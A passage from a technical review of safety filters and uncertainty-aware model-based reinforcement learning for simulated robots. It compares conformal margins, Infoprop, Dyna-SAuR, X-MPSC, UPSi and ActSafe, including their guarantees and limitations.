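where α₁ is the initial miss rate. This holds for any sequence of data, however the policy changes. With the learning rate of 0.05 that they used and both miss rates at 0.2, the difference is at most 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100. The bound also says nothing about when the misses occur. At a 2% target, 20 misses in 1,000 steps are acceptable even if they all occur in a row as the cart approaches the edge. Huriot and colleagues accordingly call their guarantee soft. Zhou and colleagues' theorem goes further than this method allows, because it treats the long-run rate as a probability that applies at every step.

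In a simulated robot maze, Trakas and colleagues required the probability of a barrier loss above the margin to be at most 30% at every step. Adaptive conformal prediction exceeded this limit at least once in 99.5% of 200 runs, a related method that adjusts the margin directly did so in 65.5%, and their own method did so in none.

The method starts with a large margin known to be safe and gathers evidence for smaller ones. In one example, each step without a miss multiplies the evidence that the miss rate is below 10% by 1.05, and each miss multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 consecutive steps without a miss, the evidence exceeds 20, which is enough for 95% confidence. The method can check the evidence at every step without weakening this guarantee. Because a certificate concerns past conditions, the method also needs a known limit on how much the risk can have risen since.

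In the maze, the best version reduced the average margin by 48% and the average time to finish from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. A 30% risk per step is far too high for a certificate, because after ten steps the paper's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is above 97%.

### When the margin permits no action

A larger margin leaves fewer permitted actions, and eventually none. To stay where it is, a system must satisfy h(s) − q ≥ (1 − φ)h(s), so the margin q can be at most φh(s). Zhou and colleagues' quadrotor had to reach a height of 3 without exceeding 3.2. At a height of 3 and zero speed, h is 0.12, so with φ = 0.7 the quadrotor could not hover at its goal if the margin were above 0.085. If the margin were above 0.7, no action would be permitted even at the safest state, because h is never greater than 1.

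This problem occurs routinely with adaptive conformal prediction. With a target miss rate of 2% and a learning rate of 0.05, a single miss can take α_k from 0.02 to −0.029. The margin is then infinite for about 30 steps, and the long-run guarantee relies on counting those steps as covered. No action satisfies SafeCARL's condition when the margin is infinite, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain what the controller should do then.

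CAPSULE's slack ensures that its optimisation problem always has a solution, but it reduces safety. If the slack ε never exceeds a known value ε_max, h can fall as low as −ε_max/φ. With φ = 0.1, a slack of 0.01 at every step allows h to reach −0.1. CAPSULE penalises slack without limiting it, so the designer does not know this lower bound in advance. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) also warns that slack variables can compromise a filter's safety guarantee.

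Huriot and colleagues switch to a learned safety policy when the margin becomes infinite. In a navigation task with camera images, their adaptive filter averaged 20 steps per 1,000 with a negative learned safety value, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold, but the robot reached 0.80 goals per run instead of 1.16. The learned value function may itself be wrong, and Huriot and colleagues do not certify the safety policy. Trakas and colleagues instead assume that their initial large margin always leaves a permitted action. For a high-dimensional robot with a learned model, finding such a margin is as hard as finding a reliable bound on the model's error.

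CRABS could include the margin in training by requiring h ≥ c at every prediction from a certified state. If training succeeded, the certified policy's action would satisfy the margin throughout the certified set, so the safeguard would always have a fallback action. If the margin were too large, training would fail to find a certificate that includes the starting state, and the designer would discover the problem before running the robot.

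## Keeping the system where the model is reliable

A method can keep the system away from states and actions where the model is poor, instead of enlarging the safety margin there. The model then has to be accurate only where the system goes. The *certain region* is the set of states and actions where the model's epistemic uncertainty is below a chosen threshold, and some methods treat leaving it as a failure, like driving the cart off its track. UNISafe did this in a latent state, while the methods below use the original state variables.

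Keeping a high-dimensional system in a smaller region could greatly reduce the data its model needs. Under the earlier worst-case grid argument, halving the range of every input divides the number of cells that need data by 32 for the cart and pole and by about 8 million for the Walker. Conversely, extending every range by 10% multiplies the number of cells by 1.6 for the cart and pole and by 9 for the Walker.

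### Telling ignorance from randomness

To find where the model is certain, a method must distinguish uncertainty due to lack of data from randomness in the system. An ordinary ensemble rollout mixes the two. At each step it picks one network at random and samples from its prediction, so disagreement among the networks enters the simulated trajectory as if it were noise. Using a one-dimensional random walk, Frauenknecht and colleagues show that this makes simulated paths spread out much more than real ones.

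Infoprop, a rollout method that the same group introduced in 2025, takes the disagreement out of the simulated trajectory and uses it to decide when to stop. Suppose that each of E networks predicts a mean μₑ and a covariance Cₑ. Infoprop first fuses the predictions, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise:

C̄ = [ (1/E) Σₑ Cₑ⁻¹ ]⁻¹ and μ̄ = C̄ (1/E) Σₑ Cₑ⁻¹ μₑ.

C̄ estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The spread of the networks' means around μ̄ estimates the epistemic uncertainty:

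Δ = (1/E) Σₑ (μₑ − μ̄)(μₑ − μ̄)ᵀ.

Suppose one network predicts a pole angle of 0.10 radians with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another predicts 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The fused prediction is 0.106 radians, with an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.013 and an epistemic one of 0.017.

Infoprop then draws a sample ŝ from the ensemble and estimates which real state it corresponds to. The estimate is a Gaussian with

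mean = μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and covariance = (I − K)C̄, where K = C̄(C̄ + Δ)⁻¹.

In one dimension, K is the aleatoric share of the total variance, 0.34 in the example. A sample of 0.13 radians therefore becomes an estimate of 0.114, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Over many samples, the estimates again have covariance C̄, so disagreement no longer inflates the simulated noise.

If the networks agree perfectly, K is the identity matrix and the remaining covariance is zero. The more they disagree, the wider the remaining distribution. Infoprop uses this distribution's entropy to measure how much information about the real system the rollout has lost. A rollout ends if the entropy of a single step exceeds one threshold, which means it has left the region where the model is certain. It also ends if the total entropy over all its steps exceeds a second threshold, because small losses can build up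 even inside that region.

Infoprop has worked on a real robot. In *Learning to Race in Minutes* (2026), the Mini Wheelbot, a unicycle robot that must constantly balance, learned to race around a track from 11 minutes of real-world data. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the learned controller substantially outperformed one that planned with a nonlinear model. This result is about how quickly the robot learned and doesn't address safety.

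### A safety filter learned inside the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents Dyna-SAuR, which learns a safety filter from Infoprop rollouts. The designer supplies a definition of failure and some initial data, but no equations of motion and no known set of viable states. Dyna-SAuR looks for states from which some policy can avoid both failure and uncertainty for a limited time with high probability. Each round has four steps:

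1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the data so far.
2. Train the filter entirely in simulated rollouts, which end when the system fails or leaves the certain region.
3. Train the control policy on simulated and real data, with the filter correcting its actions. This takes 40,000 real steps.
4. Add the new data to the old, which should enlarge the certain region and allow a less restrictive filter in the next round.

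The filter divides the possible actions with a flat surface, allows those on one side, and replaces any other action with the nearest allowed one. A network describes the surface by a vector u with one entry per motor and a length between 0 and 1. Its direction indicates which side is allowed, and its length indicates how much to forbid. The allowed actions a satisfy

w·a ≥ (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, where w = u/‖u‖ and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w.

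The cart has one action, a push from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The filter allows pushes from −0.5 to 1 when u = 0.25, and from −1 to −0.5 when u = −0.75. An earlier method learned w and the offset separately, so the same surface could be described in many ways and some surfaces lay outside the range of possible actions. When Dyna-SAuR learned w and the offset this way on CartPole, it could not learn a reliable filter that still allowed high reward.

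During training, the filter earns 1 for each step on which the system stays safe and certain. Leaving either condition ends the rollout with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments. If the system stays inside for T steps, the discounted total is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

The value is 98.7 for a failure after 500 steps, the length of a full episode, and 100 for no failure. The learned value must be accurate to about 1% to tell the two apart. The exact discount mattered little on CartPole, where 0.98 and 0.995 gave similar returns and failure counts.

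A small penalty for restrictive filters discourages needless corrections. Dyna-SAuR also starts many rollouts shortly before earlier failures, where the filter can still learn to prevent them, and others along high-reward trajectories, where an overcautious filter would lose the most reward. Filter training ends when simulated episodes stop getting longer, even if some still end in failure, so Dyna-SAuR has no rigorous guarantee, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge.

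### CartPole and Walker

Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated systems, with ten random seeds each. In CartPole, the cart has to reach position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, without letting the pole lean more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). The Walker has to move forward while keeping its height between 0.8 and 1.2 and its torso within 0.9 radians of upright. Staying below the upper height limit requires foresight, because a robot that has jumped too hard cannot correct the mistake in the air.

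The comparison included PPO-Lag and DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting with a simulator. A third method, Infoprop-Dyna, used the same kind of model as Dyna-SAuR but had no safety mechanism.

| | CartPole | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State dimension | 4 | 17 |
| Action variables | 1 | 6 |
| Initial data | 30,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |
| Failures with Dyna-SAuR | At most 1 per seed | At least 100 times fewer than the other methods |
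| Return among the safe methods | Highest | Similar to PPO-Lag |
| Time to train the filter once | About 40 minutes | About 7 hours |

On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR therefore had at most ten failures in all ten runs, close to Luo and Ma's goal of zero. The paper plots the Walker's failures on a logarithmic scale without listing the counts. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most reward in both tasks, so the filter did reduce reward.

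The Walker has far more state dimensions than the two to four in which Luo and Ma tested CRABS, but it needed 133 times as much initial data as CartPole. The paper attributes this to the Walker's six motors. At each state, the filter must determine whether the model is accurate over an entire half of the action space, so the data must cover the actions densely, though only for a small range of states. Two tasks are too few to establish a growth rate, but if each extra motor multiplied the requirement by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.7, and a four-legged robot with 12 motors would need more than a billion steps.

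These initial steps were not safe either. For CartPole they came from a stabilising controller, and for the Walker from a partly trained policy that could balance and step forward. In both cases the researchers added noise and replaced every second action with a random one. This stage had no safety constraints, and the failure counts exclude it. PPO-Lag and DH-RL had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison was fair in this respect. The paper notes that logged data from any other policy would also work, which helps if a company already has records of its robot operating.

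### Planning with five tubes

A predictive safety filter can also use an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider et al., 2024) introduced X-MPSC, in which each of five networks predicts its own tube of possible trajectories. The filter accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the safety limits and end in a terminal set. This set initially covers the starting states of a safe but poorly performing controller, then grows to include states from which the filter has found a safe plan.

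The safety argument assumes that the tubes, or the space between them, contain the true trajectory. Gronauer and colleagues call model accuracy a very strong assumption, since a model is accurate only where it has data. Their filter relies on the terminal set to keep the system near states covered by the data, and does not explicitly test whether the model is accurate.

The tests of X-MPSC used four simulated systems with 2, 4, 8 and 12 state variables, and started from 8,000 safe steps, or less than three minutes of experience at 50 steps per second. X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations than the other methods, although one of them did about as well on the 12-variable drone. Adding a physics model whose parameters were wrong by 20% reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone.

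The computing time for each plan grows with the cube of the combined number of state variables, action variables and constraints, and with the square of the network width. Gronauer and colleagues therefore used at most 20 units per hidden layer and placed constraints on at most two state variables.

### UPSi and its ellipsoids

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit test for uncertainty. Its filter, UPSi, fuses the five predictions as Infoprop does. A state and action are in the certain region if the average of the diagonal entries of the matrix K is at least ξ, a threshold between 0 and 1. The average is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when disagreement dominates.

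For each plan, UPSi calculates one ellipsoid per step, {s : (s − z)ᵀP⁻¹(s − z) ≤ 1}, where z is the centre and P describes the shape:

1. Start at the current state, with P = 0.
2. Move the centre to the fused prediction μ̄.
3. Stretch the ellipsoid according to the linearised dynamics, then add another ellipsoid for the predicted noise. Call the shape of an ellipsoid that encloses the sum Q.
4. Add a ball whose radius e is the largest possible error from linearising. The new shape is P′ = (1 + 1/τ)Q + (1 + τ)e²I, with τ chosen to keep it small.

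A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and contains only certain states and actions, and the last ellipsoid lies in a terminal set. If Q is a ball of radius q, the fourth step gives a ball of radius q + e in any number of dimensions, so it avoids the square-root factor that Koller and colleagues introduce by enclosing boxes in ellipsoids.

UPSi's theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach if, inside the certain region, the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias and no network underestimates the noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that bias is typically negligible if the networks have enough capacity, and that a suitable initial variance can enforce the noise assumption. The theorem also requires smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover a foot striking the ground.

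In a simulated test of the theorem, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 cart-pole trajectories. The test used known noise limits and smoothness constants, and a model made highly accurate by a large amount of training data.

The version of UPSi tested as a safety filter left out the linearisation error and the feedback controller that keeps the system near its plan, and it checked for certainty only at the centre of each ellipsoid. It also turned the safety limits into strong penalties. If UPSi found no plan, it continued with the last one, and when that ran out, it applied the learner's unfiltered action. According to the paper, these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

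The ellipsoids were also smaller than a strict guarantee would need. An ellipsoid needs a radius of 5.1 standard deviations to contain 99% of a 12-dimensional Gaussian, but UPSi used 3.2 on the drone, which contains only 40%. As with Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, this may affect safety much less than the 40% suggests, because the drone's limits apply only to its roll and pitch. If the predicted variance is right, each angle on its own stays within 3.2 standard deviations with 99.9% probability.

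Frauenknecht and colleagues compared UPSi with X-MPSC on three systems, using eight seeds each. UPSi had fewer violations during training and earned about the same reward as learners with no filter. Its advantage was larger on the cart-pole and drone than on the pendulum. They suggest that X-MPSC lacks protection against model exploitation, which becomes a bigger problem in more dimensions. The violations appear as curves, but the paper gives figures for how the filters operated:

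| System | State dimension | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Actions changed by UPSi | UPSi planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.56% | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 7.15% | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.65% | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among the eight seeds. UPSi changed most of the drone's actions, though many changes may have been tiny. A drone cannot wait ten seconds for each action, so this implementation works only in simulation. Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow optimisation and the simplifications as main limitations.

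### When the model is wrong and confident

Dyna-SAuR and UPSi infer error from disagreement, so they can fail wherever the networks agree on a wrong prediction. The certain region then includes states where the model is inaccurate, the filter lets the system go there, and training can favour policies that go there to exploit the error. UPSi is especially vulnerable because it uses disagreement to decide whether a state counts as certain, but not to widen its ellipsoids. These allow only for noise and linearisation, so they include no margin for an error that all five networks share. The Gaussian process ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues do widen with epistemic uncertainty.

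*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain region. In an appendix, the researchers checked this for CartPole, using the first five models from one training run. They chose two slices of the state space, one varying the cart's position and speed and the other the pole's angle and angular velocity, with the remaining two variables at zero. They divided each slice into a grid of 81 by 81 states and tried 32 random actions at every state, for a total of about 420,000 tests per model.

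Every tested state and action in the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01. The accurate region was also considerably larger than the certain region, so the threshold was cautious. This is direct evidence against the objection, but only for a system with four state variables, and only on slices where two of them are zero. The check also covers only single steps, while the filter learns from long rollouts. Under the earlier rollout bound with a Lipschitz constant of 1, an error of 0.01 per step could reach 0.42 after 42 steps, which is the pole's maximum permitted lean. The paper has no such check for the Walker, where Luo and Ma's remark suggests more trouble.

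Frauenknecht and colleagues reply more generally that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of error if the networks have enough capacity. Some of the experiments may not meet that condition. UPSi's networks have two hidden layers of only 16 units each, even for a drone with 12 state variables and four actions. When Abbas and colleagues fitted a curve with an ensemble of networks that were too small, the networks' predictions agreed but were wrong. Dyna-SAuR's networks are much larger, with four hidden layers of 200 units, so this criticism applies less to them.

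The threshold is also difficult to choose. Dyna-SAuR sets its thresholds with heuristics based on the current model's training data. If a threshold reflects the model's typical uncertainty on those data, most of the training distribution will count as certain, even if the model is inaccurate there. Luo and Ma described this case, and Singh found ensembles that were overconfident even on their own training episodes.

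The designer could instead choose the threshold from errors on held-out transitions. The uncertainty estimate would then only have to rank errors correctly, which Singh's ensemble did quite well over long rollouts. But if the model were inaccurate nearly everywhere, the certain region might be too small to contain the starting state. UPSi's theory rules this out by assuming that the initial region contains a set in which a known controller can keep the system safe.

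A single certainty score can also hide low certainty about one variable. UPSi averages certainty over all the state variables. With two variables, the average can't reach a threshold of 0.9 if either scores below 0.8. With 12 variables, it can reach that threshold even if one, such as the drone's roll angle, scores zero, as long as the others average about 0.98. Requiring every variable with a safety limit to meet the threshold separately would prevent this.

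### Exploration lost to caution

A filter that forbids unfamiliar states also prevents the learner from collecting data there. The region where the model is certain can then grow only as far as the model generalises beyond its data. This was enough on CartPole, where the initial region was far from the goal but expanded until the policy could reach the goal.

On the Walker, the region where the model is certain expanded less and the return stagnated. The robot still learned a walking gait that was absent from its initial data. The paper lists expanding this region efficiently in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation and suggests active exploration as a remedy.

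Gronauer and colleagues found a similar conflict on the pendulum, which has a two-dimensional state. X-MPSC can delay the growth of its terminal set by several rounds, and a longer delay reduced both violations and reward.

One way to resolve the conflict is to change the goal over time. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) had wheeled robots seek out states where an ensemble's predictions disagreed, then penalised that disagreement when the robots had a task to do. This collects informative data, but avoiding uncertainty at deployment does not make the earlier exploration safe.

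*ACTSAFE* (Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) warns that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. Its algorithm is pessimistic about safety, accepting a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst model compatible with the data. In the first phase, ActSafe chooses the accepted policy that should encounter the most epistemic uncertainty. In the second, it is optimistic about reward and chooses the accepted policy with the highest reward under the most favourable compatible model.

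A model is compatible if it stays within βσ of the mean everywhere, as in the Gaussian process bound. The safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics are among the compatible models in every episode. ActSafe must also start with at least one policy known to be safe. Under these conditions, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

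A further result concerns how long exploration takes. To come within ε of the best reward that ActSafe can safely reach, the number of episodes n must satisfy

n/(γβ⁴) ≥ a constant × (H + 1) T⁶ (1 + √s)⁴ s / ε²,

where γ is the information gain, T the episode length, s the state dimension and H the number of times the safe set expands. Going from 4 state variables to 17 multiplies the right-hand side by 36. The left-hand side is the greater obstacle. Since β² grows like γ, it grows like n/γ³, and for a Matérn kernel this is certain to increase without limit only if the number of inputs is below ν. With ν = 5/2, even a pendulum has too many inputs. The safety guarantee does not depend on this condition, but the promise of eventually finding a good policy does.

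With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on a pendulum and a cart-pole. A version that ignored model uncertainty when judging safety did incur costs. ActSafe's pessimism led to lower final reward than the unsafe versions achieved.

For camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent world models and treats its members as the set of possible models. The safety theorem no longer applies because nothing ensures that this set contains the true dynamics. ActSafe suggests that recalibration could help with neural networks, but recalibration corrects only average coverage.

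They tested this version on three Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds each. Every method first collected data for 200,000 steps in which safety did not count. After that, ActSafe incurred much lower costs than LAMBDA, CPO and a version of SafeDreamer, with slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In versions of the tasks that gave reward only for success, ActSafe got far more reward than a learner that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded its cost budget only once. In these versions, exploration improved the final policy with little loss of safety. But the budget limits only expected total cost, so individual collisions can still occur.

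ActSafe deliberately visits places where data are scarce, so its uncertainty estimate must be accurate there, where a neural ensemble is hardest to check. Dyna-SAuR could explore more cautiously by heading for the most uncertain states inside its certain region. This would not require trusting the model any further, but progress could be slow in a system like the Walker, where even a slightly larger region may take many times as much data.
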